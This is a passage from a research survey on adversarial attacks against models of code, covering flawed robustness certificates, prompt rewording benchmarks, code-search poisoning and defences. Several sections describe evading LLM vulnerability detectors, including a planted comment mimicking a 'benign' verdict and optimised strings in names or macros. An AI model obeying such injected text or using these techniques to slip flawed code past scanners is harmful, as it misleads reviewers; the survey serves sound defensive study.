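A simple classifier shows how badly the guarantee can fail. Suppose it labels a function "defective" whenever the first parameter's name has fewer than ten letters. Given a defective function whose first parameter is called `hex`, it labels all 100 copies correctly, because three random edits can't make the name longer than six letters. If the function has seven identifiers, the formula certifies the prediction against three renamings. But renaming this one parameter to a 40-letter word changes all the votes, because random edits will practically never shorten it to fewer than ten letters. No real network is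 this crude, but the proof assumes nothing about the network, so it should hold for this one too.

The flaw affects every radius from 1 upwards. The attacker may choose any new name, so its misspellings need not overlap with those of the old name, and there may be no copy of x′ that matches a copy of x. The resemblance between a name and its misspellings is probably also why EnBecome reduces accuracy so little without retraining, since the model can still get some information from `enQv`.

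#### Multiplying probabilities that are not independent

The proof has another gap, which would remain even if the altered names were completely hidden. The attacker can overturn only correct votes from copies that left a changed name intact. The proof estimates the share of such votes by multiplying the share of correct votes by β, which assumes the model is equally likely to be right whether or not a changed name is visible. This assumption may be false, and the attacker chooses which names to change.

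Suppose again that there are seven identifiers, with one visible in each copy, and that the model is right when the visible name is any of five particular names and wrong when it is one of the other two. The share of right votes is then 5/7, or 0.714. For two changed names, the product rule gives a loss of 0.714 × 2/7 = 0.204. That leaves 0.510, which is still a majority, so the rule certifies the answer. But an attacker who changes two of the five helpful names can make every vote that depended on them wrong. Only 3/7 of the votes, or 0.429, would then be right, so the majority would be wrong.

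The safe rule subtracts the full chance of overlap:

p_low − β > 0.5.

This makes almost no difference in the unanimous example, where r is still 3, but it matters when the votes are divided. The safe rule also does not use p_high, which the paper's formula sets slightly too low.

### What masking gets right

Han's proof closely follows the one by Zeng and colleagues for RanMASK, a method that classifies English text. RanMASK replaces each selected word with the same mask symbol. If it masks every word that differs between two texts, the masked copies are identical, so this part of their proof is sound.

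Their theorem also handles the overlap correctly. It multiplies the chance of overlap by β, the probability that the model is right given that an altered word is visible. (Han and colleagues use β for the chance of overlap.) But this probability depends on which words the attacker alters, so in practice Zeng and colleagues replace it with the overall share of right votes. They justify this with an experiment in which the two were very close, but the experiment chose the altered positions at random, which an attacker wouldn't do. So the theorem holds, but the radii calculated with this shortcut are approximate. *MaskPure* (2024) uses the same shortcut. Setting the factor to 1 is the safe choice, and Levine and Feizi, whose work on images inspired RanMASK, had done so, according to the 2021 version of Zeng and colleagues' paper.

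Masking also lowers accuracy. In classifying news articles by topic, RanMASK was 96.2% accurate with 40% of the words hidden and had a median radius of one word. With 90% hidden, the radius rose to five words and accuracy fell to 91.1%. On film reviews, achieving a radius of two words lowered accuracy by about ten points, and training failed when 90% of the words were hidden, because a review's sentiment may depend on a single word such as "love". Zeng's group trained the classifier on masked text, a step that EnBecome omits.

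Defending against some attacks requires especially heavy masking. *CR-UTP* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2024) studied universal triggers, short phrases that mislead a language model in almost any text, much as the declaration `int introsorter = 0;` misled code2vec on several methods. If one visible word of the trigger is enough to fool the model, most masked copies must hide the whole trigger. For a two-word trigger, each word must be hidden with a probability above √0.5, or about 71%. In the paper's tests, raising the share of hidden words from 30% to 80% reduced the attack's success by only about 6% but reduced accuracy by about 35%.

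#### Repairing the certificate for code

EnBecome could get a valid certificate by using the safe rule and replacing each selected name with a placeholder that doesn't depend on the name, such as a number for its position. The function with seven identifiers and 100 correct votes would then have a proven radius of 3. Han and colleagues didn't test this variant. Without retraining, it might be much less accurate, because the model would lose most of the information in the names.

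Normalisation replaces all the names, so it covers any number of renamings with a single run of the model. A repaired version of smoothing would give a weaker guarantee and need more runs, so it would be worthwhile only if the few names left in each copy improved accuracy enough to make up for both.

EnBecome reduced the success of the tested attacks, and that measured result doesn't depend on the proof. It also works on models whose weights are secret. But its published radii are not guarantees. Its claim to be first also needs qualifying, because SymC and a certificate for malware detectors both came with proofs in 2023.

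Even a correct proof would cover only changes to identifiers. Adding even one short line of dead code puts a program outside the radius. EnBecome reduced the CODA attack's success rate on defect detection from 44.39% to 11.70%, but this is an empirical result with no guarantee.

The algorithm also needs the true label as an input, and gives no radius when the vote disagrees with that label. This works for a test set, but someone scanning new code doesn't know the true label. They could instead certify the label that wins the vote, preferably choosing it with one batch of copies and estimating the limits with another, as RanMASK does. The guarantee would then be only that the label stays the same, whether or not it is correct.

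### Counting insertions and deletions

Certificates based on edit distance cover added and removed tokens as well as replaced ones. The edit distance between two sequences is the smallest number of single insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) developed such a certificate for sequence classifiers, noting that there was little earlier work on smoothing for some kinds of input, including source code. The method deletes each element at random with probability p_del and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on the shortened copies. The paper applied it to malware detection, where the input is an executable file's byte sequence. With the detector MalConv, *RS-Del* reports a certified accuracy of 91% at an edit distance of 128 bytes, meaning that 91% of test files got the right label and no edit of up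 to 128 bytes could change it. When the deletion and masking rates were equal, *RS-Del* certified more files at every radius than a masking method that covers only substitutions.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, extended the method to more than two classes and applied it to English text. Suppose an attacker replaces r words. With probability p_del^r, a copy loses all of them, and what remains is the same for the original and the attacked text. The attacker can therefore influence at most a share 1 − p_del^r of the copies. If μ₁ is a lower limit on the winning label's share of the votes and μ₂ an upper limit on the runner-up's, the attacker could take that share from the first and add it to the second. The winner stays ahead if

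μ₁ − μ₂ > 2 · (1 − p_del^r).

With p_del = 0.9, μ₁ = 0.95 and μ₂ = 0.05, this holds up to r = 5. The full proof shows that insertions and deletions do no more harm than substitutions, so the same radius covers any mixture of the three. The proof avoids both of EnBecome's errors because a deleted word leaves no trace and the bound subtracts the full probability of overlap.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Accuracy without → with smoothing | Median radius |
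|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 94.84 → 93.33 | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 93.47 → 88.26 | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 98.02 → 97.81 | 6 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.16 → 98.28 | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 94.22 → 92.07 | 8 |

The median radius of 6 on spam and unreliable news is the maximum possible at the 90% deletion rate used there, because a seventh edit could overturn even a unanimous vote. A higher rate raises this maximum but leaves the model with fewer words. *AdaptDel* (Huang et al., 2025) varies the deletion rate with the input. In language tasks, this increased the median number of texts covered by a certificate by a factor of up to 10^30.

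Edit distance is an awkward measure for source code because a simple change can require many edits. Renaming a variable that occurs 12 times is one change to a programmer but 12 token edits, more than any median radius in the table. Inserting the Java statement `System.out.println("Found");` adds nine tokens, which also exceeds every median radius. Edit distance has the same problem for executables if an attacker can append thousands of harmless bytes to a file.

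The radius also includes edits that should change the answer, such as replacing `<` with `<=` and introducing a bug. If a defect detector labels the original program correctly and has a certified radius of 1 around it, it must mislabel the faulty version. Huang and colleagues mention a similar problem in sentiment analysis, where one adjective may decide the right answer. A certificate for code needs to cover a set of changes that preserve the correct answer, and a limit on the number of edited tokens doesn't define such a set.

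### A certified answer can still be wrong

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate measures how far an input is from the nearest input for which the model gives a different answer. Researchers often call this the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is correct only if the model's answer for the original input is right. They can check that in experiments because they have the true labels. A deployed model, however, may receive a program that an attacker has already altered, and the certificate may then apply to a wrong answer.

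A certificate can still tell us something about a program that has already been altered. If the altered program has a valid radius of 3 and the attacker changed at most three names, the model would have given the original the same answer. But we must know that the attacker stayed within that limit. Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers, because each one marks a region they needn't search. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

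Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates can improve security, but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead people to neglect other precautions, resulting in "security theater". How serious this risk is depends on whether the certified limit reflects a real constraint on attackers. A small limit on changes to an image keeps them hard to see, but renaming ten variables in a program takes hardly more effort than renaming one, and someone who writes a malicious program from scratch can choose all of its names. Even RNNS, which renamed fewer variables than MHM or ALERT, renamed 3.6 on average, more than twice EnBecome's mean radius on defect detection.

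## What large language models change

Most of the defences so far alter a model's training or design. A programmer who uses a large language model through a company's service can change neither, because the company keeps the weights. The programmer controls only the input and what happens to the model's answer.

Large language models also receive code comments, which parsers usually drop from the syntax trees that some other models use. A language model processes comments, code and instructions as a single text, so a comment in a file can act as an instruction. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, tested this on models that label functions as vulnerable or benign. They added a comment that looked like the detector's own output with the verdict "benign". It fooled the models 55 to 99% of the time, without any search for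 an effective wording.

Language models also write programs. A type prediction can be checked against the correct label, but many different programs can solve the same task, so researchers check whether the generated code passes tests.

### Rewording a programming task

In a typical test of code generation, the prompt contains the first line of a Python function and a docstring, which briefly describes what the function should do. The model writes the rest. HumanEval, a standard collection, has 164 such tasks, and another, MBPP, has 974.

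*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) altered these prompts in more than 30 ways, including misspelling words, translating descriptions into another language and back, and changing the style of function names. In another version of the tasks, the prompt also contained the first half of a correct solution, which *ReCode* altered by renaming variables, turning `for` loops into `while` loops or inserting dead code. Human annotators judged that over 90% of the altered prompts kept their meaning.

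One clumsily worded MBPP task is to write a function "to determine whether all the numbers are different from each other are not". The model InCoder-6B solved it by checking that the number of distinct values equals the length of the list. When back-translation improved the wording to "see if all numbers differ from each other", InCoder wrote `!=` in place of `==`, so its function always gave the opposite answer. CodeGen-16B wrote correct code to remove the lower-case letters from a string when the function was named `remove_lowercase`. When the name was changed to `removeLowercase`, its code converted the whole string to lower case.

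For each task and each kind of change, ReCode creates s random versions of the prompt. An attempt counts only if the model's programs pass the tests for all s versions. If the model makes n attempts and r of them count, then

robust pass@k = average over tasks of [ 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k) ].

This is the chance that at least one of k attempts, picked at random from the n, is among the r that count. With n = 10 and r = 4, the chance is 0.40 for k = 1 and 0.98 for k = 5, so a benchmark that allows several attempts can hide a lot of fragility.

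Two further measures use k = 1. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks with the original prompts, but only 42 when it must succeed on every version. The robust drop is (60 − 42) / 60, or 30%. If rewording breaks 18 of the tasks the model had solved and helps it solve 10 it had failed, Wang and colleagues count both as instability, which affects 28 of the 100 tasks, or 28%.

Robust pass@k depends on s as well as on the model. If s is 5 and each version has an independent 95% chance of success, all five succeed only 77% of the time. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) uses a less strict measure, the proportional drop in the ordinary pass rate, so its percentages aren't comparable with ReCode's.

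In ReCode's tests, CodeGen was more robust than InCoder and GPT-J. Larger models and more varied training data gave better worst-case results, and changes to the syntax of half-written code did the most harm. These models are now very old, and ReCode draws its changes at random rather than searching for the most harmful ones.

#### Typing errors that end up in the code

In *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added typing errors or out-of-place synonyms to prompts, or had a language model rephrase them. On HumanEval, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B wrote a correct program 55.1% of the time with clean prompts, 44.9% with typing errors and 44.2% with synonyms. Rephrasing the whole description made almost no difference (55.8%). The much larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B also did worse on noisy HumanEval prompts.

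Some of this noise damages the task. In one prompt, the synonym tool replaced the parameter `y` with "atomic number 39", apparently because Y is the chemical symbol for yttrium. In another, the typing errors put characters into a function's name that Python doesn't allow. A model that copies such a line exactly can't produce a valid program. ReCode avoided this problem by leaving variable, function and type names unchanged when it altered descriptions.

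*Brittlebench* (2026) found the same kind of failure on HumanEval. Splitting words in the prompt made performance collapse almost completely, because models copied the splits into their code and wrote names like `numbe r`. The logic was often right, but the program couldn't run. Such scores mostly measure whether a model repairs misspelled names, which matters to users but is different from understanding a reworded task.

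Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, looked for the smallest change to a task description that makes a model's program wrong. Smaller changes were enough on complex tasks and on advanced topics such as multi-threading. The paper dates from November 2026 but tested only Gemini-pro, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon 7B, all from 2023 or earlier. The pattern may well hold for newer models, since even a small change can cause an error when a task is near the limit of a model's ability.

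### Hiding a vulnerability from a language model

Many software projects automatically scan code before accepting it. Sun and colleagues studied an attacker who, after a scanner flags their code, tries to get it accepted without fixing the flaw. They tested six language models on 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions.

The attack puts a short string where it doesn't affect what the program does. The string can be a variable's new name, a comment, the name of an unused macro, or part of a block that the compiler skips or a branch that never runs. Sun and colleagues used gradients to find strings that worked on ten sample functions with Qwen2.5-Coder, a 14-billion-parameter model. They then used the same strings on all the other functions and models.

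The middle column below gives the share of flagged functions that the model stopped flagging under at least one of the five attacks. The last column gives the share of all 5,000 functions that the model still flagged under every attack. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Flagged before the attack | Evaded by at least one attack | Flagged despite all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0 | 99.7 | 0.1 |
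| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 22.4 | 99.4 | 0.1 |
| CodeAstra | 69.1 | 95.0 | 3.5 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 99.0 | 87.7 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 87.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6 | 44.0 | 41.2 |

GPT-5-mini did much better than the rest, and no single attack succeeded against it more than 28% of the time. But it also flagged 54% of harmless functions, and would be right only about 60% of the time on an equal mix of vulnerable and harmless code. Its bias towards "vulnerable" could account for some of its resistance, because such a bias may make it harder for an attack to change the answer to "benign". The bias isn't enough to make a model resistant by itself, though, since StarCoder2 flagged nearly every vulnerable function and strings in macro names alone still evaded it 87% of the time.

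The attackers also had no access to GPT-5-mini's weights, which can make a large difference. Against Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the renaming attack worked 27% of the time with a string from the smaller model and 93% with one optimised on the 32B model itself. Strings from the 32B model raised the success of renaming against GPT-5-mini only from 10.6% to 13.4%. An attack optimised on GPT-5-mini itself might still do far better, so the 44% is a lower limit.

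#### Misleading names and useless safety checks

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared six language models with UniXcoder, a much smaller model they had fine-tuned for the task. For each attack, they used up to 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions per language from BigVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities.

Their six attacks were edits designed by hand rather than found by search. Renaming a function to contradict the correct label worked on both language models and UniXcoder. So did adding a call that looks like a safety check but leaves the flaw in place. Giving variables alarming names and hiding dangerous library functions behind safe-sounding macros generally failed. Adding a safe use of a risky function made some models more likely to predict "vulnerable" and others more likely to predict "safe".

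| Model | Average relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −4.4% |
| UniXcoder | −6.1% |
| o3 | −13.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | −14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −14.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | −18.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −19.1% |

GPT-4o's first place calls for some caution because the average lets gains cancel losses. Across four of the attacks, GPT-4o's accuracy on C++ rose by 6.7%. Wu and colleagues attribute this largely to its accuracy on one set of safe functions, which was already low before the attack and so could not fall much further. On unaltered code, UniXcoder was the most accurate model, with an F1 score of about 0.85 compared with 0.61 to 0.66 for the language models. But it had trained on other functions from BigVul, while the language models got only an instruction.

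GPT-4o was thus the most robust model in Wu's study but lost 87% of its detections in Sun's. These results are compatible because the studies tested robustness differently. Wu's group averaged the effects of fixed edits on vulnerable and safe code, while Sun's group optimised the text and counted a success if any of five attacks worked. Optimisation alone makes a large difference. In one of Sun and colleagues' comparisons, random text in a comment evaded the detector 13% of the time, while optimised text evaded it 92% of the time.

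### Moving the wrong code up the search results

A code search engine usually uses a model to turn each piece of code into a vector in advance. When someone types a query, the engine turns it into a vector too and returns the code whose vectors are closest.

The attack in *Vulnerable Code Search* changes only names. It uses gradients from a small model, CodeT5+, to choose names that bring irrelevant code closer to a chosen query. It favours words similar to those in the query and keeps the original naming style, such as words joined by underscores. For each query, the researchers replaced 10% of the irrelevant candidates with altered versions. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank on a scale of 0 to 100.

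| Search model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 74.1 | 1.8 |
| OASIS | 80.6 | 6.0 |
| Nomic-embed-code | 83.0 | 6.0 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 87.1 | 9.5 |

The attack used no information from the last three models. Nomic-embed-code is about 60 times the size of CodeT5+, and Voyage-code-3 is a commercial service whose weights are secret. Names that mislead one search model evidently mislead others too, whereas Yefet and colleagues found no significant transfer between models in their early experiments.

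This test is harsh because every altered candidate targets the one query the model has to answer. In a more realistic version, 20 queries shared a collection of 500 pieces of code, with one altered piece aimed at each query. Nomic-embed-code's score fell by 14 points to 66.8, but the correct code appeared in the top five results as often as before. An attacker could still take first place for a chosen query, but pushing the correct code far down the results would require many altered files.

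The researchers also gave the candidates directly to two 2026 language models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro, and asked them to pick the function that matched a detailed description. They altered only two of the wrong candidates. These are average accuracies over five programming languages, in percent.

| Model | No attack | Attack that keeps the naming style | Attack with any names |
|---|---|---|---|
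| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.6 | 77.0 | 90.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 95.0 | 78.0 | 91.4 |

Dropping the style rule made the attack slightly stronger against the search models but much weaker against the language models. The unrestricted attack tends to produce long, incoherent names, which mostly failed to mislead the two language models. Plausible but wrong names misled them much more often.

### Code without names

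A compiled program usually contains no variable names or comments, so tests on machine code can show whether names are the only reason code models can be fooled. In *Fool Me If You Can*, Uhm, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied six models that decide whether two pieces of machine code do the same thing. Analysts use such models to find known malware or known bugs in programs whose source code they don't have. All six are specialised networks rather than general language models, and the one called Gemini is unrelated to Google's.

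Uhm and colleagues produced 9,565 variants of 620 programs by applying eight kinds of semantics-preserving change, such as reordering instructions, swapping registers and adding junk code. Even replacing a single instruction can change a program's behavior. For example, `mov rax, 0` and `xor rax, rax` both set a register to zero, but the second also changes the processor's status flags, so one can safely replace the other only if nothing reads those flags afterwards.

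The kinds of changes that fooled a model depended on how it represented the program. BinShot was sensitive to moving blocks of instructions around, while Gemini and Genius, which unlike BinShot use the graph of possible paths through a function, were more resistant. BinShot also accepts at most 256 tokens, which limits how much an attacker can usefully add.

The harder attack makes unrelated code look similar, so malware, for example, can pass for a harmless program. In the best case, it succeeded 100% of the time with an average of fewer than 15 added instructions. Removing names alone therefore doesn't make a model robust, although we can't infer from these results how a general language model would handle the same machine code.

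### Whether stronger models are more robust

Some evidence suggests that more capable models are more robust. Larger models did better in ReCode, and GPT-5-mini resisted evasion far better than GPT-4o. But Wu and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and robustness. Of the language models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate on unaltered code and lost the most under attack. The score of Voyage-code-3, the best search model before the attack, fell by 78 points.

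Greater capability seems to help against some changes more than others. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro handled incoherent names, which had easily fooled code2vec, fairly well, but they still lost about 17 points of accuracy when the names were misleading but plausible. Names usually describe what code does, so a good model learns to rely on them, with some justification. More training on ordinary code may strengthen that reliance. This explanation also fits the agents mentioned earlier, which were misled by realistic transformations even though they ran on frontier models.

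Few of these experiments used recent models. Only the code search attack used the two newest models tested, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro. The newest model in the detector experiments was GPT-5-mini, and the newest models in the six-model comparison were from mid-2025.

#### Step-by-step reasoning

A model that works through a task before answering might notice that a name or comment is misleading. But a longer chain of steps also gives a small perturbation more chances to make the answer wrong.

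Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, compared direct answers with answers that began with pseudocode, a plan for the program in informal language. They used two sets of difficult Python tasks and altered only the task descriptions. In one example, random capital letters caused Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to switch from one scheduling algorithm to another. The table gives the average relative change in success rate, in percent, for six of the seven alterations across Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B.

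| Change to the description | Direct answer | Pseudocode first |
|---|---|---|
| Random capital letters | 9.7 | 12.7 |
| Swapped letters | 15.8 | 16.7 |
| Replaced letters | 14.5 | 19.7 |
| Added synonyms | 12.5 | 8.0 |
| Changed word endings | 10.1 | 22.1 |
| Translation and back | 10.3 | 6.4 |

Planning before answering made the models more sensitive to damaged words and less sensitive to rewording that kept the sentences intact. These differences may be partly due to chance. In the averages, an improvement counts the same as a loss. DeepSeek-Coder also solved only about 22 of the 298 tasks in one set (7.4%) when it answered directly, so solving two more or two fewer changes its success rate by 9% in relative terms.

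Requiring a plan can also lower performance on unaltered prompts. GPT-5-mini's success rate on one task set fell from 55.2% to 49.0% when it had to write pseudocode first. Liu and colleagues didn't test this model on altered prompts.

Models trained to reason at length are a separate case from models that reason only because the prompt tells them to. In Wu and colleagues' comparison of vulnerability detectors, the three reasoning models (o3, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) lost 15.4% of their accuracy on average, and the other three language models lost 12.7%. With only three models in each group, that difference is too small to mean much.

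In their translation experiment, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 both translated about 89% of unaltered Java programs correctly into Python. After semantics-preserving changes to the Java code, GPT-4o got 83.9% right and o3 got 78.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 also lost more accuracy than any of the models without reasoning.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models did well on a different benchmark, which scrambled programs or deleted parts of them. They measured how much these changes reduced the overlap between each translation and a reference text. On one kind of scrambling, o3's score fell by 47%, from 16.8 to 9.0, while GPT-4o's fell by 64%, from 28.5 to 10.2. So o3 lost a smaller share of its score but still ended below GPT-4o. It's also unclear what a correct translation of a program with missing parts would be.

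These results don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in many other ways. A better experiment would run the same model with its reasoning switched on and off. For now, GPT-5-mini, which reasons before answering, is the best example of reasoning helping, but the translation results are evidence against a benefit.

### Defences that leave the model alone

The simplest defence is to warn the model. Liu and colleagues told models that a description might contain misspellings or odd synonyms and asked them to work out the intended meaning. Performance became more stable, especially for direct answers. But the warning also raised Qwen's success rate on one set of unaltered tasks from 26.2% to 32.4%, so it may have helped simply by making the instructions more explicit.

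A model can also correct the prompt before it starts, provided it can follow the instruction to do so. When Yang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B to correct typing errors, a safety check rejected 74% of its corrected prompts because their length differed from the original's by more than half.

They also had the model write 32 programs for each task, replaced the names in each program with standard placeholders, and grouped programs with identical syntax trees. A program from the largest group passed the tests 54.3% of the time for prompts with typing errors and 56.7% for prompts with synonyms, about as often as a single program written from a clean prompt. But picking from the largest group raised the result for clean prompts by a similar amount, to 65.2%, so the gap between clean and noisy prompts remained.

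For generated code, a syntax check would catch the broken names in *Brittlebench*. InCoder's reversed function is valid Python, but its docstring contains examples with the expected answers, and running any of them would have exposed the mistake.

Vulnerability detectors need other methods. Sun and colleagues removed comments and preprocessor directives from the code before giving it to the model. This stopped every attack that used comments, macros or skipped blocks, but had no effect on renaming or dead branches. It also changed the results on unattacked code, where Llama 3.1 flagged 1,685 vulnerable functions instead of 1,552. This increase may only mean that the model became more likely to flag any function, whether or not it was vulnerable.

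They also tried a small version of randomized smoothing, with five copies of each function and at most two renamed variables per copy. The success rate of renaming attacks fell from 43% to 35% on Llama 3.1, and by less than three percentage points on two other models. The effect was probably small because each copy changes so few names. If a function has ten names and each copy changes two, the name the attacker chose disappears from at least three of the five copies only about 6% of the time. EnBecome, which did better on StarCoder and CodeLlama, changes far more of the names and makes more copies.

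Normalisation could go further. As well as removing comments and unused directives, a tool can delete branches that never run and give all local variables neutral names. Together these steps would erase all five hiding places, although Sun and colleagues didn't test the combination. An attacker might respond with a branch that never runs for reasons too complicated for the tool to prove. Neutral names would also stop the code search attack, which changes only names. But they would probably make code search much worse, because a query such as "fastest way to load data" often finds the right code through its names.

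Retraining isn't clearly better, even for those who can do it. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on examples of all five attacks and then searched for new strings. The success rate of attacks through comments fell from 42% to almost zero, but the success rate of renaming attacks rose from 43% to 90%.

A traditional static analyser can also check the detector's answer. It looks for known patterns of insecure code, and a reassuring comment has no effect on it. But static analysers can miss many flaws. Wu and colleagues found that, on about 200 small programs with known labels, Claude Sonnet 4 had an F1 score of 0.875, while the analysers CodeQL and Semgrep scored 0.090 and 0.040. On code like this, the analyser would probably also miss a flaw that an attacker has hidden from the language model.

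## How much has been studied, and why so little in places

Bielik and Vechev wrote in 2020 that the adversarial robustness of models of code had gone "largely unnoticed", and a later count supports them. In *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), Chen, Sun and colleagues searched six databases for papers on attacking or defending such models and found only six from 2018 to 2020, including Bielik and Vechev's own. The total rose to 52 by the end of 2023 and 68 by August 2024. The early figure is slightly too low because they counted the 2020 work of Ramakrishnan and colleagues under 2022, when it was formally published.

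*A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) collected 79 papers. Adding the two totals would count many papers twice, and both include papers on other threats. Sixteen of the 68 papers describe backdoor attacks, and the 79 also cover leaks of private data.

Although specialists had noticed the problem by 2024, people who build vulnerability detectors still seldom test for robustness. Wu and colleagues reviewed 149 papers on security in AI for code and found that robustness measures "appear only sporadically" in evaluations of bug and vulnerability detectors.

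### Where the work lies

Chen's group found 40 papers on adversarial attacks and nine on defences against them. These counts somewhat exaggerate the imbalance, since some of the 40 also propose defences. Chen and colleagues list Bielik and Vechev's paper only as a white-box attack, although most of it concerns defence and its attack uses no gradients. Pan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense Methods for Deep Learning Models*, list the same paper as a black-box attack. Their tables contain 32 entries for attacks and 29 for defences. Of the 29 defences, only eight are forms of adversarial training. Ten others address backdoors, and five, all for malware, train a second model on the first one's output probabilities.

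The next table counts the 40 attack papers by task. A paper that attacks several tasks counts under each, and the table leaves out some rarer tasks.

| Task | Attack papers |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability or defect detection | 14 |
| Authorship attribution | 13 |
| Clone detection | 10 |
| Sorting programs into classes, such as the problem they solve | 9 |
| Code summarisation | 6 |
| Method naming | 4 |
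| Code generation | 4 |
| Type prediction | 1 |

The main experiment on abstention and representation refinement, in Bielik and Vechev's paper, concerns type prediction, a task that no other paper in this collection studies.

Classification dominates the 40 attack papers. Only ten of them (25%) target models that write code or descriptions of code, not counting method names. In research on large language models for software engineering, by contrast, generation tasks make up about 71% of the total, according to a 2024 review cited by Wu and colleagues.

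Small models are also studied much more often than large ones. CodeBERT appears in 24 of the 68 studies, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 in 12 each, and GPT-4 in one. Pan's 2026 table of 17 attacks on finished models includes no general-purpose large language model. Most of the experiments on such models described above date from 2025 and 2026, too late for the 2024 surveys to include.

The range of programming languages is also narrow. CodeSearchNet covers six languages, but 11 of the 68 studies used its Python part and seven used its Java part, while no more than three used any of the others. Of the 15 code generation benchmarks that Wu and colleagues list, nine contain only Python.

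Pan and colleagues call renaming the most common attack, and 14 of the 17 attacks in their table use it, but only four use renaming alone. Nine insert code, and nine rewrite constructs such as loops, conditions or constants. Researchers have thus studied structural changes a good deal, at least in work on attacks. These changes need study because, according to Yang and colleagues, models of code are most sensitive to changes in syntactic structure.

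Most attacks also assume that the attacker can see the model's probabilities. Of the 40 attack papers, 33 describe black-box attacks, but Yang and colleagues found only one attack that needs only the final label. It inserts dead code, using CodeBERT as a stand-in for the target model to find the best place.

### Few papers on abstention or guarantees

None of the nine defences in the 2024 review lets the model abstain or provides a provable guarantee about its answers. Pan and colleagues discuss refusing to classify an input in only one sentence, where they warn that it may make a system less responsive. They mention randomized smoothing only as part of a method for detecting altered code.

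This absence is partly due to how researchers search for papers. Chen and colleagues searched by combining 37 terms for models and tasks with 11 for security, such as "adversarial attack" and "data poisoning". None of the 11 covers certification, verification, abstention or invariance. Their list of defences omits SymC and *RS-Del*, although both appeared in 2023 and are relevant. It also omits the contrastive training of Jain and colleagues and Wang's normaliser for authorship models.

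Adding these papers doesn't much change how well each topic has been studied. The evidence on abstention under attack still comes from essentially one experiment, and the evidence on guarantees still comes from SymC, the certificates for malware detectors and EnBecome's flawed proof.

### Which explanations have evidence behind them

Researchers have built attacks despite the undecidability of program equivalence by using rewrites that preserve a program's behavior by construction. Undecidability still limits guarantees, because a proof can cover a list of rewrites but not every equivalent program.

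It also makes mistakes easy to overlook. Pan and colleagues list 16 common "equivalent" rewrites, one of which turns `i++` into `++i`. If `i` is 3, then `y = i++` sets `y` to 3 but `y = ++i` sets it to 4, so the rewrite is safe only where nothing uses the result. Another replaces `float` with `double`, which can change how a calculation rounds. Chen and colleagues warn that existing evaluations don't fully check whether altered programs are valid and behave as before. In some reported successes, the attack may therefore have changed the correct answer.

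The lack of an agreed distance between programs is a better explanation for the shortage of certificates, because a certified radius has to be expressed in some unit of distance. Pan and colleagues note that researchers usually measure changes to images with a mathematical norm, but for code they report how many altered programs still compile and function as before. Those figures show whether the changes are valid but don't measure their size.

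The available measures of the size of a code change can contradict each other. Suppose a function has 100 tokens and five variables. Renaming a variable that occurs four times changes 4% of the tokens and 20% of the variables. Inserting a nine-token print statement adds 9% to the tokens and changes none of the variables. Renaming is therefore the smaller change when measured by tokens but the larger when measured by variables. Some proofs don't need a measure of distance. For example, SymC's proof covers any number of harmless reorderings.

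Structural edits need a parser, and in Bielik and Vechev's experiment they took 70 times as long as renaming, but still only 7 milliseconds per program. At that rate, one pass over a million programs would take almost two hours, a serious burden if every round of training needs new edits. Ramakrishnan and colleagues avoided most of this burden by rewriting programs in advance. Parsing slows adversarial training, but it can't explain much of the neglect, since 13 of Pan's 17 attacks go beyond renaming.

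The time needed for retraining is a better supported explanation for the gaps in research. Adversarial training took Wang and colleagues more than 20 days. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, Li and others (2023) compared five kinds of adversarial training and found that the results of min-max training depended on how often it generated new adversarial programs. Li and others suggest accepting longer training in return for more robustness. However, training time doesn't explain why abstention has been neglected, since anyone can add a confidence threshold to a finished model without retraining it.

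Outsiders can't use adversarial training or representation refinement on closed models. This matters more now than it did before 2024, when the most studied models, such as CodeBERT and CodeT5, were openly available. Some research is still possible without access to the weights. Yang and colleagues describe work by Zhang and others in which a small seq2seq network produced adversarial programs that also fooled large language models. According to Chen and colleagues, the same researchers used prompt instructions to reduce the attack's success on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

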